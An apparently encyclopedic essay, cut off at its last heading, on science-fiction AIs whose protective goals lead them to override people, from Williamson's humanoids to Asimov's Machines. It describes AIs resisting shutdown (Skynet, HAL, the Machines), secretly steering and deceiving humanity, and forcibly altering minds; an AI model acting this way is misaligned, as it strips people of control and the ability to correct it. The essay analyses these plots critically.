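# Fictional AIs whose plans to save humanity horrify the people they save

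## What these stories have in common

These stories share a long-running science fiction plot. People face a danger such as war, accidents, misery or sometimes extinction. Someone builds an artificial intelligence that can act on a large scale and gives it a protective goal, such as keeping people safe, alive, at peace or happy. The AI works out a plan to achieve that goal, but people reject the plan when they see what life under it would be like, often after the AI has started carrying it out.

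Examples range from Jack Williamson's 1947 story about robots that guard people so closely that people have nothing left to do, to works of the 2020s. The machines do not malfunction and they bear no grudge, but their logic may still be flawed, and the humans' horror may be more than an emotional reaction. In the extreme cases, people refuse to be saved even from extinction, and whether any rescue could be worse than extinction is a hard question.

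### The machine's argument

With the robots and the scenery taken away, most of these plots contain the same short argument:

1. This good (safety, say) outranks all others.
2. This danger threatens it.
3. Only this plan removes the danger.
4. So the machine must carry out the plan.

Philosophers call an argument valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. The premises may still be false. "All fish can fly; a trout is a fish; so a trout can fly" is a valid argument, even though trout can't fly. "Logically perfect" can only mean valid, because logic can be used to test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether safety really does outrank everything else. A machine's perfect logic guarantees only that it made no mistake in getting from the first three lines to the fourth.

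If the people who refuse admit that the argument is valid, they must deny at least one of its three premises to reject the conclusion. Someone who thinks the danger is remote denies premise 2, and someone who thinks people could deal with it themselves denies premise 3. More often, people in the stories complain that a safe life with nothing else in it is not worth having, and so deny premise 1.

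The people being saved do not need to know which premise is false before they refuse. If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise is false too, and a person may well be surer that nobody should lock up the human race for its own good than that safety outranks everything. Horror at the plan is then a reason to re-examine the premises, but it does not prove that one is false, since people have also recoiled from vaccination.

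The argument also has a gap, depending on how strongly the machine takes premise 1. If "outranks" only means that safety is worth more than any other single good, line 4 does not follow, because freedom, work, friendship and other goods might together be worth more than the extra safety the plan brings. Line 4 follows only if the ranking is what philosophers call lexical, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the first letter settles the matter and later letters count only in a tie. If *S*(x) is how safe people are under plan x, then on a lexical ranking with safety first, plan A is better than plan B whenever *S*(A) > *S*(B), however small the difference and whatever else people lose under A.

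Suppose plan B lets people live as they like, with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each year, while plan A removes that chance by confining everyone to a padded room for life. A lexical ranking puts A first, and would do so even if the chance under B were one in a trillion. If safety merely had a very large weight, the small risk would have to be weighed against lifelong confinement, and B might well be the better plan. So most of the horror is already in premise 1, before the machine does any reasoning.

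The case for the plan also rests on an unstated premise that whoever knows the best plan is entitled to carry it out. A person could agree that the plan is the best one available and still deny that a machine, or anyone else, may impose it on people who say no.

A machine that is cleverer than its critics probably deserves a lot of deference on premises 2 and 3, which are mostly questions of fact. If it predicts wars or accidents better than people do, it has a claim to be believed about them. The case for deferring to it is much weaker on premise 1, which is about what matters most. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. If he is right, a machine's intelligence is no evidence that its builders gave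 it the right goal. A brilliant machine might also think better about ethics, but it could work out that people value their freedom and still have no goal that gives it a reason to leave them free.

### Four machines with other motives

Many famous fictional computers do terrible things to people without fitting this plot. Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) has probably the purest case of a machine that hates people. Governments build military supercomputers to fight a third world war, and the computers link up into a single mind, AM, which kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive indefinitely to torture. This looks a bit like what a machine with a badly chosen protective goal might do, since AM's captives cannot die of old age and AM is enraged when four of them escape it through mercy killing. But AM wants them to suffer, and it offers no argument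 about their own good that they could examine and reject.

Skynet, the defence network in the *Terminator* films, acts to protect itself. In *Terminator 2* (1991), its operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to shut it down, and it starts a nuclear war to stop them. Its reasoning would fit the four lines above, but the good in premise 1 is Skynet's own survival, which nobody else has any reason to put first. A rescue machine may also resist being switched off, since it can't protect anyone once it is off. It then defends itself in order to protect people, and those trying to switch it off are fighting something that claims to be on their side.

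HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is ordered to give the crew accurate information and also to hide the mission's real purpose from them. In the accompanying novel, HAL breaks down because these orders conflict. When the astronauts discuss disconnecting it, HAL concludes that they are endangering the mission and kills most of them. Conflicting orders are like contradictory premises, from which any conclusion validly follows, so valid reasoning is no safeguard. The rescue machine has nearly the opposite problem, because it has one overriding goal and nothing that competes with it.

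The remaining possibility is an AI that is indifferent to people. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) imagines a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goals of a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human. Its top goal turns out to be making paperclips, so it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The paperclip maximiser, as people now call it, has nothing against humanity, but its goal doesn't take human beings into account.

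The paperclip machine's argument also has the same form as the rescue machine's, with paperclips in premise 1, so the form alone cannot be what sets the rescue stories apart. The difference is that people would readily agree with the rescue machine's first premise. No reader is tempted to agree that paperclips matter more than anything, but many parents would sincerely agree that nothing matters more than keeping their children safe. Those parents would still let their children ride bicycles, while the rescue machine takes the premise literally and makes no allowance for such risks. Bostrom presents the paperclip case as one way of failing to give a superintelligence "the supergoal of philanthropy". The builders in the rescue stories believe they have given their machine exactly that goal.

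In AI research, alignment means making an AI system pursue what people actually want or value. The paperclip maximiser is an obvious failure of alignment. The rescue machine is a less obvious one, because people do want what it pursues but don't want to sacrifice everything else for it.

### Čapek's robots and the Frankenstein complex

The play that introduced the word "robot", Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), already includes a plan to rescue humanity, but the planner is a man. Čapek, a Czech writer, wrote the play in 1920 and set it on an island where a factory makes artificial workers. They are organic, closer to what later writers would call androids, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* derives their name from *robota*, a Czech word for statute labour. Harry Domin, the general manager, expects that within ten years they will produce so much that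 goods will have practically no price. He expects poverty to end and everybody to "live only to perfect himself".

Alquist, the company's builder, thinks this sounds too much like Paradise, and says that there was something good in service and some kind of virtue in toil. Domin does not really dispute this, replying, "Perhaps, but we cannot reckon with what is lost". His reply is a clear example of a lexical ranking, because he concedes the loss but refuses to weigh it.

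Ten years later, workers have rioted against the robots, governments have armed the robots, and robot soldiers have massacred more than seven hundred thousand civilians in one occupied territory. Women have also stopped having children, so humanity is dying out under Domin's plan before the general revolt begins. Dr Gall, who runs the factory's physiological department, explains that people are becoming superfluous because there are so many robots. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies, and manufacturers keep ordering robots "like mad".

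The robots' revolt belongs to another kind of story. "I want to be master over people," says Radius, the robot in charge of the library. The robots' manifesto orders them to kill all mankind, preserve the factories and railways, and then get back to work. Gall blames himself because he secretly altered a few hundred robots to make them more irritable and more human. Helena, Domin's wife, had urged him to do it, hoping that robots with souls would not hate people. Busman, the business manager, points out that Gall altered only about one robot in a million. He instead blames the number of robots, as the company made far too many because customers kept buying them. Neither explanation gives the robots a protective goal, so they are much closer to AM than to Domin.

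Critics in London gave the robots so much attention that Čapek wrote to *The Saturday Review* to protest that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots" (reprinted in the online guide *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*). His protest had little effect. Isaac Asimov, who began writing robot stories at about 20, remembered the science fiction of his youth as having one robot plot, in which the robot destroys its maker. He attributed this to the influence of Frankenstein and Rossum. Roger Clarke quotes him calling this plot a "dull hundred-times-told tale".

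Asimov called the fear behind that plot the "Frankenstein complex". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Frankenstein Monster* describes it as the old fear of being punished for impious creation, which Asimov extended from living creatures to machines. The name is slightly unfair to Mary Shelley, whose monster starts out gentle and becomes dangerous after his maker and everyone else reject him.

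The same entry calls Asimov's complaint "a trifle disingenuous", since Eando Binder published a sympathetic robot story called "I, Robot" in January 1939, before Asimov had published any of his own, and several earlier writers had done something similar. There were tyrants too, such as the robot in Harl Vincent's "Rex" (1934), which takes over the world and is about to remake humanity in its own image when its regime falls. But friendly robots were common enough by 1940 that Asimov seems to have been less alone in rejecting the monster plot than he later claimed.

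The term first appeared in his story "Little Lost Robot", in the March 1947 issue of *Astounding*. Wiktionary's *Frankenstein complex* gives as its source a line in which a character concedes that the complex "has a certain justification—hence the First Law in the first place." The first of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics forbids a robot to harm a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. Asimov meant it as a safeguard against the monster that turns on its maker, but it is also a protective goal with top priority, which is premise 1. In July of the same year, *Astounding* printed Williamson's "With Folded Hands", in which the robots never rebel and follow a very similar rule to the letter.

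## Protection from every harm

The protective goal in "With Folded Hands" comes out of a war. On the planet Wing IV, a scientist called Sledge discovers rhodomagnetics, a fictional force related to rhodium and its neighbouring metals roughly as magnetism is related to iron. It makes faster-than-light travel possible, but it can also split most heavy atoms, and the war that follows destroys his planet. Sledge, full of remorse, builds the humanoids, small black robots with a single central brain, and gives them a Prime Directive: "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". He also makes the brain proof against human interference so that nobody can turn the robots into weapons.

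This precaution is sensible given what he has just lived through, but it also causes much of the harm, because when Sledge later changes his mind about the humanoids, he is locked out along with everyone else. He has been running from them for nearly fifty years when he reaches Two Rivers, a small town on another planet, and takes a room over the garage of Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids. The humanoids have just opened a showroom down the road.

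### How the humanoids take over Two Rivers

In the 1947 *Astounding Science Fiction* text, the takeover is peaceful and mostly legal. The humanoids offer every household a free trial, and people who like the service sign their property over to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for it. Underhill refuses. By the end of the next day, one of his salesmen has quit because the man's new humanoid says he no longer has to work. A customer wants a refund on an android bought last week. The bank, where the humanoids have just made a very large deposit, won't lend Underhill any more money and wants its loans repaid on time. The trucking company that delivers his stock now belongs to the Institute. A humanoid tells him, "You have no choice, really," and later invites him to consult his own lawyer.

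The humanoid is right about that. Nobody forces Underhill's neighbours to sign, and most of them seem glad to. But once enough of them have signed, he has nobody left to do business with, and it no longer matters whether he consents.

When Underhill absent-mindedly drives through a stop light, a humanoid pulls him over and explains that driving is much too dangerous for human beings, so every car will soon have a humanoid driver. *Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006) lists some of the other bans. Underhill's wife, Aurora, may not cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces, and she may not read novels, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. The humanoids also prevent suicide. If people still can't bear living this way, the humanoids operate on their brains to remove the urge to rebel and even the memory of having rebelled.

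Sledge's last invention is a rhodomagnetic beam, which he and Underhill aim at the brain on Wing IV. It fails, and the humanoids take Sledge away for surgery. He wakes up cheerful, convinced that a brain tumour had deluded him into thinking he invented them. On the way home, Underhill's humanoid driver asks what is wrong, and he quickly tells it that he is perfectly happy. He sits in the car with folded hands, since there is nothing left for him to do.

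### Why the bans never stop

The humanoids' rule seems good, but it is hard to say where they should have stopped following it, because it sets no limit.

A humanoid takes the wheel because it drives better than Underhill does, not because driving is unusually dangerous. Suppose the chance of an injury is *p* when a person does something and *q* when a humanoid does it instead. If any gain in safety outranks everything else, the humanoid should take over whenever *p* is greater than *q*. Humanoids don't get tired, drunk or distracted, so *q* is close to zero for almost everything, while *p* is always at least a little higher. The humanoids therefore take over cooking too, and by the same rule they would have to take over whittling and climbing ladders. The rule would leave people with more to do if the robots were clumsier.

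Let *h* be how bad the injury would be and *c* how much people value doing the activity themselves. If choice is weighed against safety, the humanoid should take over only when (*p* − *q*) × *h* is greater than *c*. This rule would probably have robots handle bomb disposal and let Aurora go on cooking in her own kitchen. The humanoids act as though *c* were zero for every activity and every person.

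The word "obey" in the directive doesn't supply the missing *c*, because the humanoids always put guarding first. The directive doesn't rank its three verbs, but the humanoids follow the same priority that Asimov's Three Laws state explicitly. When Underhill shouts at a humanoid to get out of his office, it leaves, because nobody's safety depends on its staying. People can presumably still order dinner, but the humanoids won't give them a sharp knife.

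The humanoids also have a strange idea of harm. One of them tells Underhill that they cannot injure anyone "unless to prevent greater injury to another". That exception might justify operating on Sledge, who has just attacked the machine that protects everybody. It can't justify operating on someone who is merely miserable and threatens nobody else, so the humanoids must not consider the brain operation an injury. Their concept of harm has no lower limit, so it includes a burnt finger and a sad novel, yet it leaves out the loss of a person's memories and will. Someone arguing with them would do better to challenge that omission than to look for a mistake in their logic.

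### Scorpions and the atomic bomb

In Larry McCaffery's *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991), Williamson said he wrote the story straight after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had begun to haunt people in the United States and he had a general feeling that inventions made with the best intentions might turn out disastrously. The story also grew out of an abandoned fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion could stand gravity, heat and radiation that would kill the man. The fragment made him think about the many ways people are inferior to machines, and he wrote in his notes that the perfect machine would prove to be "perfectly destructive".

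Williamson makes the unusual choice to set the war on Wing IV before the story begins, though a story about the bomb could easily have ended with it. The horror comes instead from the machines built to prevent another war.

Years later he noticed a more personal source. He spent his first three years on an isolated ranch in Mexico's Sierra Madre, in a house with a mud floor and curtains for doors. His mother was afraid of scorpions, kidnappers, mountain lions and bears. His father built a crib, and she kept him in it, apparently for too long, when he needed to get out and crawl. He told McCaffery that this left him with "a deep seated distrust of benevolent protection", and that as a child he had felt trapped by people he couldn't hate because he loved them.

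Williamson's memory of the crib may be partly reconstructed, since few people remember much from before the age of three and he had spent two years in psychoanalysis before he wrote the story. But he called the crib only the story's emotional source, and it fits the story well. His mother was right to keep a baby in a crib when there were scorpions on the floor, but the arrangement didn't change as he grew. Underhill is a grown man with a business and two children, and the humanoids have no concept of anyone outgrowing the need for that kind of protection.

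### The humanoids as the planned state

Stoddard reads the humanoids as a picture of government, in particular a socialist one running a planned economy. He points out that some institutions in the 1940s did promise to look after everyone, and that some people saw them as servants and others as masters. Conservatives of the time complained that regulators used the public welfare as an excuse to destroy competitive markets. In the story, the humanoids absorb every private business into one enterprise, by contract where they can. When Underhill won't sign, they bankrupt him, and a bank they now run seizes his assets. Stoddard compares this with the old socialist programme of expropriating the expropriators.

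Anders Monsen (2007) makes a similar argument in his review *The Humanoids*, in the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, citing seat belt laws and dietary laws as everyday examples. McCaffery also suggested seat belts as an example, along with urine tests, and Williamson agreed.

The parallel with central planning is good but limited. The usual practical objection to central planning is that planners don't know enough, which leads to shortages. The humanoids know everything they need to and there are no shortages, so the story raises the harder question of what would be wrong with a plan that worked. They also win Two Rivers by ordinary business methods: a better product, glossy advertising, a free trial and plenty of money. Underhill loses his agency to a competitor before he loses his freedom to anything like a state, so the story works equally well as a warning about a private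 monopoly.

Williamson's own politics don't settle the matter. Monsen reports that Williamson voted Libertarian in the 1990s, and he described himself to McCaffery as an individualist suspicious of society's control. But in the same interview he said that Western society had exaggerated individual freedom, and that total freedom could be as destructive as total control.

### The disputed ending of *The Humanoids*

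Williamson returned to the humanoids almost at once, in a serial that became the novel *The Humanoids* (Williamson, 1949). The danger is more pressing this time, because the story takes place on a planet on the edge of an interplanetary war. The physicist Clay Forester runs a secret weapons project there. In a meeting, one of the president's officers removes his disguise and reveals that he is a humanoid, so the directive apparently allows humanoids to deceive people for their own good. The humanoid explains that its fellow agents have been preparing for this crisis for ten years. It says they will end war, poverty, toil and crime, and that everyone must hand over their military equipment.

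The humanoids replace brain surgery with a drug called euphoride, which Monsen describes as reducing unhappy people to the mental state of children. They give it to Forester's wife. Schlock Value's *The Humanoids* (2021) notes that the drug seems to be reversible, which makes it a little less final than what happened to Sledge. Forester's wife does get her mind back, then leaves Forester for Frank Ironsmith, a mathematician who has accepted the humanoids from the beginning and whom they oddly leave free to do as he likes.

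Forester joins a small band of rebels with psychic powers, who plan to reach Wing IV and add a clause to the directive. With that clause, the humanoids could serve or defend people only when those people commanded it, and could not "restrain any man against his will, for men must be free".

In the novel, the robots are not defeated. Forester gains enormous mental powers and tries several times to destroy the new brain the humanoids are building, but finds that his powers don't work for destructive or hateful purposes. He meets the humanoids' aged inventor, here called Warren Mansfield, who defends them. By the end the machines have treated Forester and he no longer wants to fight them. Yet when McCaffery suggested to Williamson that psychic powers defeat the robots, Williamson did not correct him, and said that John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, had proposed that conclusion.

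It is unclear whether he has learned something or they have simply changed his mind for him. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* finds the novel more hopeful than the short story. Fantasy Literature's *The Humanoids by Jack Williamson* calls the ending "ambivalently downbeat" but finds the inventor's case for the robots almost convincing. Monsen finds a "depressing ambiguity" and compares the book with George Orwell's *1984*. Stoddard says the endorsement of the humanoids could be sincere or grimly ironic, and a reader reviewing the book in Worlds Without End's *The Humanoids* enjoys that it works both ways.

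Williamson told McCaffery that he meant the ending as a tragedy, in which the humanoids learn the psychic powers themselves and use them to brainwash everyone, and the reader sees the result through the eyes of people brainwashed into thinking they are happy. That fits the printed book far better than a robot defeat does. But it didn't come across, and Williamson said that he saw reviews from about fifty newspapers and no two reviewers interpreted the ending the same way. His plan may have made this unavoidable, because a man who sincerely came to accept the humanoids would describe them in much the same words as a man whose brain they had altered. Ironsmith's freedom is the best evidence for the cheerful reading, since it suggests that the humanoids will loosen their control over people they don't consider dangerous, but it could just as well be a reward for collaborating.

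### Watchbirds that redefine murder

Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird" (*Galaxy Science Fiction*, 1953) starts with a much narrower goal that nobody could object to, preventing murder. The government has manufacturers build flying machines that detect a person's intention to kill and knock the would-be killer down with an electric shock. At first the machines prevent many murders. Because programmers can't foresee every situation, they give the watchbirds the ability to learn, and each one shares what it learns with the others.

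The watchbirds learn to count more acts as killing than their makers intended. They stop slaughterhouse workers from killing cattle and surgeons from operating on patients, who then die without the operation. They stop people from killing insects and farmers from cutting their crops. They decide that machines can be alive too, and that switching off a watchbird would therefore be murder. The desperate manufacturers build a second machine, the Hawk, to hunt the watchbirds down. The Hawks can learn as well, and at the end of the story they begin to consider what else they might kill.

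The University of Sydney's *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley* (2026) blames the combination of this learning with the machines' "absolute literal-mindedness". Literal-mindedness explains why the watchbirds protect cattle. The makers carelessly defined murder in terms of living organisms, so a watchbird that saves a cow is only applying the definition as written. But literal-mindedness doesn't explain why stopping an engine should count as a killing, because by then the watchbirds have broadened the concept themselves.

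Williamson's robots never do this. "Guard men from harm" means much the same to them in the last scene as in the first. They follow one idea of harm all the way down to the kitchen knife, and somebody who accepted their goal would have trouble finding an invalid step. The watchbirds' argument does contain one:

1. Nobody may commit murder.
2. Cutting wheat is murder.
3. So nobody may cut wheat.

This argument would be valid if "murder" meant the same thing in both premises. But people accept line 1 because they take murder to mean the unlawful killing of a person, and line 2 is true only if murder means killing any living thing. Philosophers call this mistake equivocation. Using the wide meaning throughout would make the argument valid, but then hardly anyone would have a reason to accept line 1.

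The two failures would need different repairs. The watchbirds would not have protected wheat if their definition of murder had been limited to human victims and could not change. The same repair would not stop the humanoids, because their definition already cannot change and their victims are the people it was written to protect.

### Mill's objection and the case of suicide

Paternalism means overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. The best-known objection to it is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant," he wrote. Friends may argue, warn and plead, but they must accept the person's refusal.

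Mill argues, in part, that people generally know their own circumstances best and care most about how their own lives turn out, so outsiders who interfere will usually get it wrong. This argument, though strong against Victorian meddlers, is weak against the humanoids, because they know more than Underhill does and have no other interests to distract them.

Mill also thought that choosing is valuable in itself, because people develop judgement and self-control only by using them. He imagined "automatons in human form", much like Williamson's robots, that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles and try cases in court. He wrote that it would still be a considerable loss to exchange the men and women of his day for them, because it matters what sort of people do these things as well as whether they get done. If anything, a better robot makes this argument more urgent, since it leaves people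 with less need to use their own judgement.

Mill made an exception for children, and a humanoid might reply that every human being is a child next to a mind spanning many worlds. (Mill also made an exception for whole societies he considered backward, which modern readers find much harder to forgive.) But his test is whether people can improve through discussion and persuasion. Underhill can, and the arrival of a more intelligent mind doesn't change that.

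Mill's rule also differs from the one the rebels in *The Humanoids* want to add to the directive. Under the rebels' rule, the humanoids could never restrain anyone against his will, so they couldn't stop a murder and would have been no use on Wing IV. Mill would let them stop wars and murders but would have them leave Aurora to her cooking. Some of their bans would survive under his rule, and he would not necessarily give Underhill his car back. A driver who runs a stop light endangers other people, and once much safer robot drivers are available, anyone who insists on driving himself imposes an extra risk on every pedestrian he passes.

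Suicide is a harder case for Mill, because the harm is total and permanent. He says a bystander may pull back a man who is about to step onto a bridge that has just become unsafe, if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Some suicidal people are in a similar position. In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden followed up 515 people whom others had stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, and found that more than nine in ten were still alive or had died of natural causes. This suggests that the wish to die was temporary for many of them, though it doesn't prove that they were all glad of the rescue. Mill also allowed force with people who are delirious or too agitated to think, so his principle permits holding someone back for a while to find out what they really want.

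Someone with a painful terminal illness may have thought about dying for months, talked it over with doctors and family, and reached a settled decision. It is harder to see how Mill could allow anyone to hold this person back for ever. Mill argued against selling oneself into slavery on the grounds that freedom cannot include being free not to be free. One could try to extend that argument to death, which also ends all of a person's future choices. The comparison is not very convincing, because a slave, unlike a dead person, goes on living under someone else's will. Mill's principle seems to imply that others must eventually let the patient decide. Some readers will take that as a reason to reject the principle, and others will think it gets the case right.

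The humanoids make no distinction between the man on the bridge and the patient, so they don't find the case hard. They also show how easily someone could abuse Mill's exception. If the guardian decides who is thinking clearly, it can treat disagreement with it as a symptom. Once the humanoids blame Sledge's lifelong opposition on his tumour, nobody needs to answer his arguments.

### Robots that notice the misery

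A common complaint about these stories is that the robots are too stupid to be frightening, because a truly intelligent and benevolent machine would see that everyone was miserable and stop. Adventures Fantastic makes a mild version of this complaint, saying that the humanoids consider only physical harm and overlook the psychological harm of too much protection.

The humanoids in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" notice human unhappiness and try to eliminate it. The first one Underhill talks to claims that they have already done so on many other planets, and another says that they exist for people's happiness as well as their safety. They ban novels because sad stories upset people, and they treat unhappiness with a brain operation.

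Underhill is miserable because the humanoids have taken away his business, his car and everything else he used to do for himself. They could give it all back, which would cheer him up but expose him to ordinary accidents, or they could operate on him, which would make him just as cheerful and keep him safe from accidents. If safety and happiness are the only goods that count, surgery is clearly the better choice, and a more perceptive humanoid would notice his unhappiness earlier and operate sooner.

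Benevolence is a better answer than intelligence. A friend who made Underhill miserable would ask what she had done wrong, whereas the humanoids treat his misery as a fault in him. But to be benevolent in the friend's way, the humanoids would need a goal that included Underhill's own view of how he should live. Sledge never gave them that goal, and according to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, they could become far more intelligent without acquiring it.

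The humanoids' method also makes people's reports of happiness unreliable. Once Underhill has seen what happens to unhappy people, he says that he is happy, and any sensible person would say the same. If the humanoids asked everyone in Two Rivers how they felt, people would say they were happy whether or not it was true.

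## From protecting persons to protecting humanity

Asimov's Three Laws, in brief and in order of priority, are:

1. A robot may not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Asimov worked out the Three Laws of Robotics with John W. Campbell in 1940, and all three first appeared together in his story "Runaround" (1942). He based the First Law's ban on letting humans come to harm through inaction on Arthur Hugh Clough's "The Latest Decalogue", a satirical poem in which the commandment against killing adds that people need not try too hard to keep others alive.

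The duty to prevent harm causes most of the trouble. A robot can obey a ban on injuring people by standing still, but it can't always prevent harm. Sometimes somebody will get hurt whatever it does, and it has to judge which harm is worse. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats the stories as a thought experiment about controlling real machines, and takes an example from Asimov's first robot story. The robot Robbie snatches a little girl out of the path of a tractor without slowing down, and knocks the breath out of her. Nobody would blame him, but he has hurt a human being to spare her something worse, and a more powerful robot can apply the same reasoning to much larger harms.

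Removing the duty to prevent harm doesn't work either. In "Little Lost Robot", robots keep destroying themselves by rushing into radiation to rescue people who are in no danger from it. The company therefore builds a few robots that are forbidden to injure people but have no duty to protect them. One of these robots could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then choose not to catch it.

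### The Machines that run the economy

"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot*, after eight on a smaller scale. By 2052, four giant computers, the Machines, plan the economies of the world's four regions. They count as robots, so the Three Laws apply to them. War, unemployment and shortages have ended. The Machines can't compel anyone, but people follow their advice because it is good. Nobody can inspect the Machines, because engineers developed each one in ten steps, at each step using one electronic brain to design a more complicated one.

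Then small things start to go wrong. Steelmakers produce 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, a Spanish mercury mine underproduces, and a food plant in Tientsin lays off workers. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, fears these could be the first steps towards a final war. He has his staff ask a Machine to explain the steel figures, and it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

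Byerley tours the regions and finds that nobody in charge is worried. The head of the Tropic Region calls his Machine a labour-saving device that people could do without. The head of the European Region compares Europe to Greece under Roman rule, which was "a sort of death, but it was restful", and is content for Europe to decline quietly.

Byerley notices that several of the people behind the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, a movement of powerful men who hate taking instructions from a computer. He concludes that they are deliberately ignoring correct advice so that the public will lose faith in the Machines. He wants to outlaw the Society, sack its members and make everyone in a senior post swear they don't belong to it. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, tells him that this will fail because the Society isn't sabotaging anything.

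### Calvin's reasoning

Her argument runs like this:

1. The Machines serve all of humanity, so for them the First Law becomes a rule against harming humanity or letting it come to harm.
2. Economic dislocation harms humanity more than anything else.
3. The likeliest cause of future dislocation is the destruction of the Machines.
4. So the Machines must preserve themselves first, for humanity's sake.

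The Machines therefore quietly move their opponents out of positions where they could do damage. Rama Vrasayana's Machine never warns him to modernise his iodine plant, so he loses it to a more efficient competitor and takes a lesser job in the new plant. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the Mexican canal, resigns after getting the blame for a cave-in. Neither man is ruined, because, according to Calvin, a Machine may harm a person only minimally, "and that only to save a greater number".

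Disobedience doesn't help the Society, since the Machines allow for it in advance. Suppose a steelworks should produce 900 tons, and its manager always makes ten per cent less than the Machine tells him to. The Machine tells him to make 1,000 tons, and he makes 900, believing that he has defied it. This only works on people whose disobedience is predictable, and a manager who knew about it could try to outguess the Machine, so the Machines have a practical reason for secrecy.

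Calvin gives a different reason. Knowing that the Machines direct their future might make people unhappy and hurt their pride. The First Law forbids harm, which includes unhappiness, so the Machines must hide what they are doing.

The first step of this argument is the weakest. The First Law protects each person, and it doesn't follow that a robot responsible for many people may protect them only as a group. A Machine that plans for hundreds of millions of people has to consider totals, because almost any economic decision hurts somebody. But Calvin's restated rule doesn't mention individuals. If the Machines still keep the harm to Villafranca small, it must be because the original First Law still partly constrains them.

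Self-preservation has also moved from last priority to first. Under the Three Laws, as Clarke points out, a robot apparently must obey an order to let itself be dismantled, unless its loss would harm someone. The Machines believe losing them would harm everyone, so the exception always applies and they never have to obey an order to shut down.

### A guess that nobody can check

Byerley objects that Calvin is guessing. She agrees, but says her guess comes from a lifetime's experience with robots. Earlier in the conversation, though, she told him her method was virtually useless on the Machines because they have no personality to analyse, so her experience may not count for much here.

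The best evidence for Calvin's theory is Villafranca's complaint that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that its answer had been different the first time. If he was telling the truth, the Machine gave him bad figures, let his excavation collapse and then produced the right figures to make him look incompetent. Nobody died, as far as the head of the region can remember, but this would still be much nastier than Calvin's phrase "very slightly" suggests. However, Villafranca might well have told the same story if he had simply made a mistake, and Byerley's theory explains the other failures about as well as Calvin's does.

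People have no way of telling whether the Machine's refusal to explain itself comes from a benevolent plan or a fault. A wise Machine with a secret plan might refuse, but so might a broken one, or one that couldn't admit to an error that had harmed people, as the robot company's research director roughly suggests. If Calvin is right, the Machines will never confirm it, because doing so would cause the unhappiness they are trying to prevent.

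Asimov had used the idea that truth can be harmful in "Liar!" (1941), in which a mind-reading robot tells people whatever they want to hear. It told Calvin that a colleague loved her, and when she found out that he didn't, she destroyed its mind with a dilemma it couldn't solve. Now she accepts a similar deception of the whole world, though in the book she reveals the secret to a reporter whose news service has a potential audience of three billion.

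### "How horrible!"

Byerley protests that the Society for Humanity must then be right, and that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies, "It never had any, really." She says people were always at the mercy of the climate, war and economic forces they didn't understand. The Machines do understand those forces, and nobody can stop the Machines. "How horrible!" says Byerley. "Perhaps how wonderful!" says Calvin, because from now on people can avoid every conflict.

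Byerley's own view of history supports Calvin's argument. He says that centuries of dynastic, religious and colonial wars settled nothing, and that each kind of war died out only when social and economic conditions changed. If nobody chose those changes, the Machines are taking away less control than he thinks. His remedy is also harsher than theirs. He was ready to ban a political movement and impose loyalty oaths, while the Machines have caused a handful of executives to lose their positions. Everyone else still works, travels and argues, which is far more than Williamson's humanoids would allow.

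But being at the mercy of the weather is different from having a ruler. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind and never uses that power. Unlike a drought, the Machines have something very like a will. People have also lost the ability to correct mistakes. A country that dislikes the results of one policy can normally try another, but under the Machines its people wouldn't know there was a policy.

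Calvin doesn't know where the Machines are leading humanity. She suggests the best future might be a farming society with fewer people, complete urbanisation, a rigid caste system or anarchy, and that the Machines should take people there, preferably without telling them. She wants Byerley to welcome a managed life without knowing what it will be like.

Her case is nevertheless harder to answer than the humanoids' case, because her premise 1 ranks the ultimate good of humanity above everything else, while theirs ranks safety first. Their premise is easy to deny, but hers is much harder, since the ultimate good of humanity presumably already includes freedom, work and friendship. Anyone who objects has to ask whether the Machines know what that good requires, and whether knowing it would entitle them to impose it.

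Asimov probably sympathized with Calvin. Reger, in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, sees the story as an early sign of Asimov's belief in unification, even against people's inclinations. Reger quotes a 1987 editorial in which Asimov wrote that someone was bound to govern him, "either a distant bureaucrat, or the neighborhood bully", and that he would vote for the bureaucrat. Deseret News, retelling the story in March 2026, holds that Asimov leaves readers to decide. The ending gives some support to both readings, since Calvin gets the last word but says "perhaps".

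In *Fantastyka i futurologia*, his study of science fiction, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem praised the story's theme as valuable both empirically and for thinking about the future. The theme is less far-fetched than a robot army. The Machines have no weapons, and they gain control because people follow their good advice until they can no longer manage without it.

### One person's harm against a total

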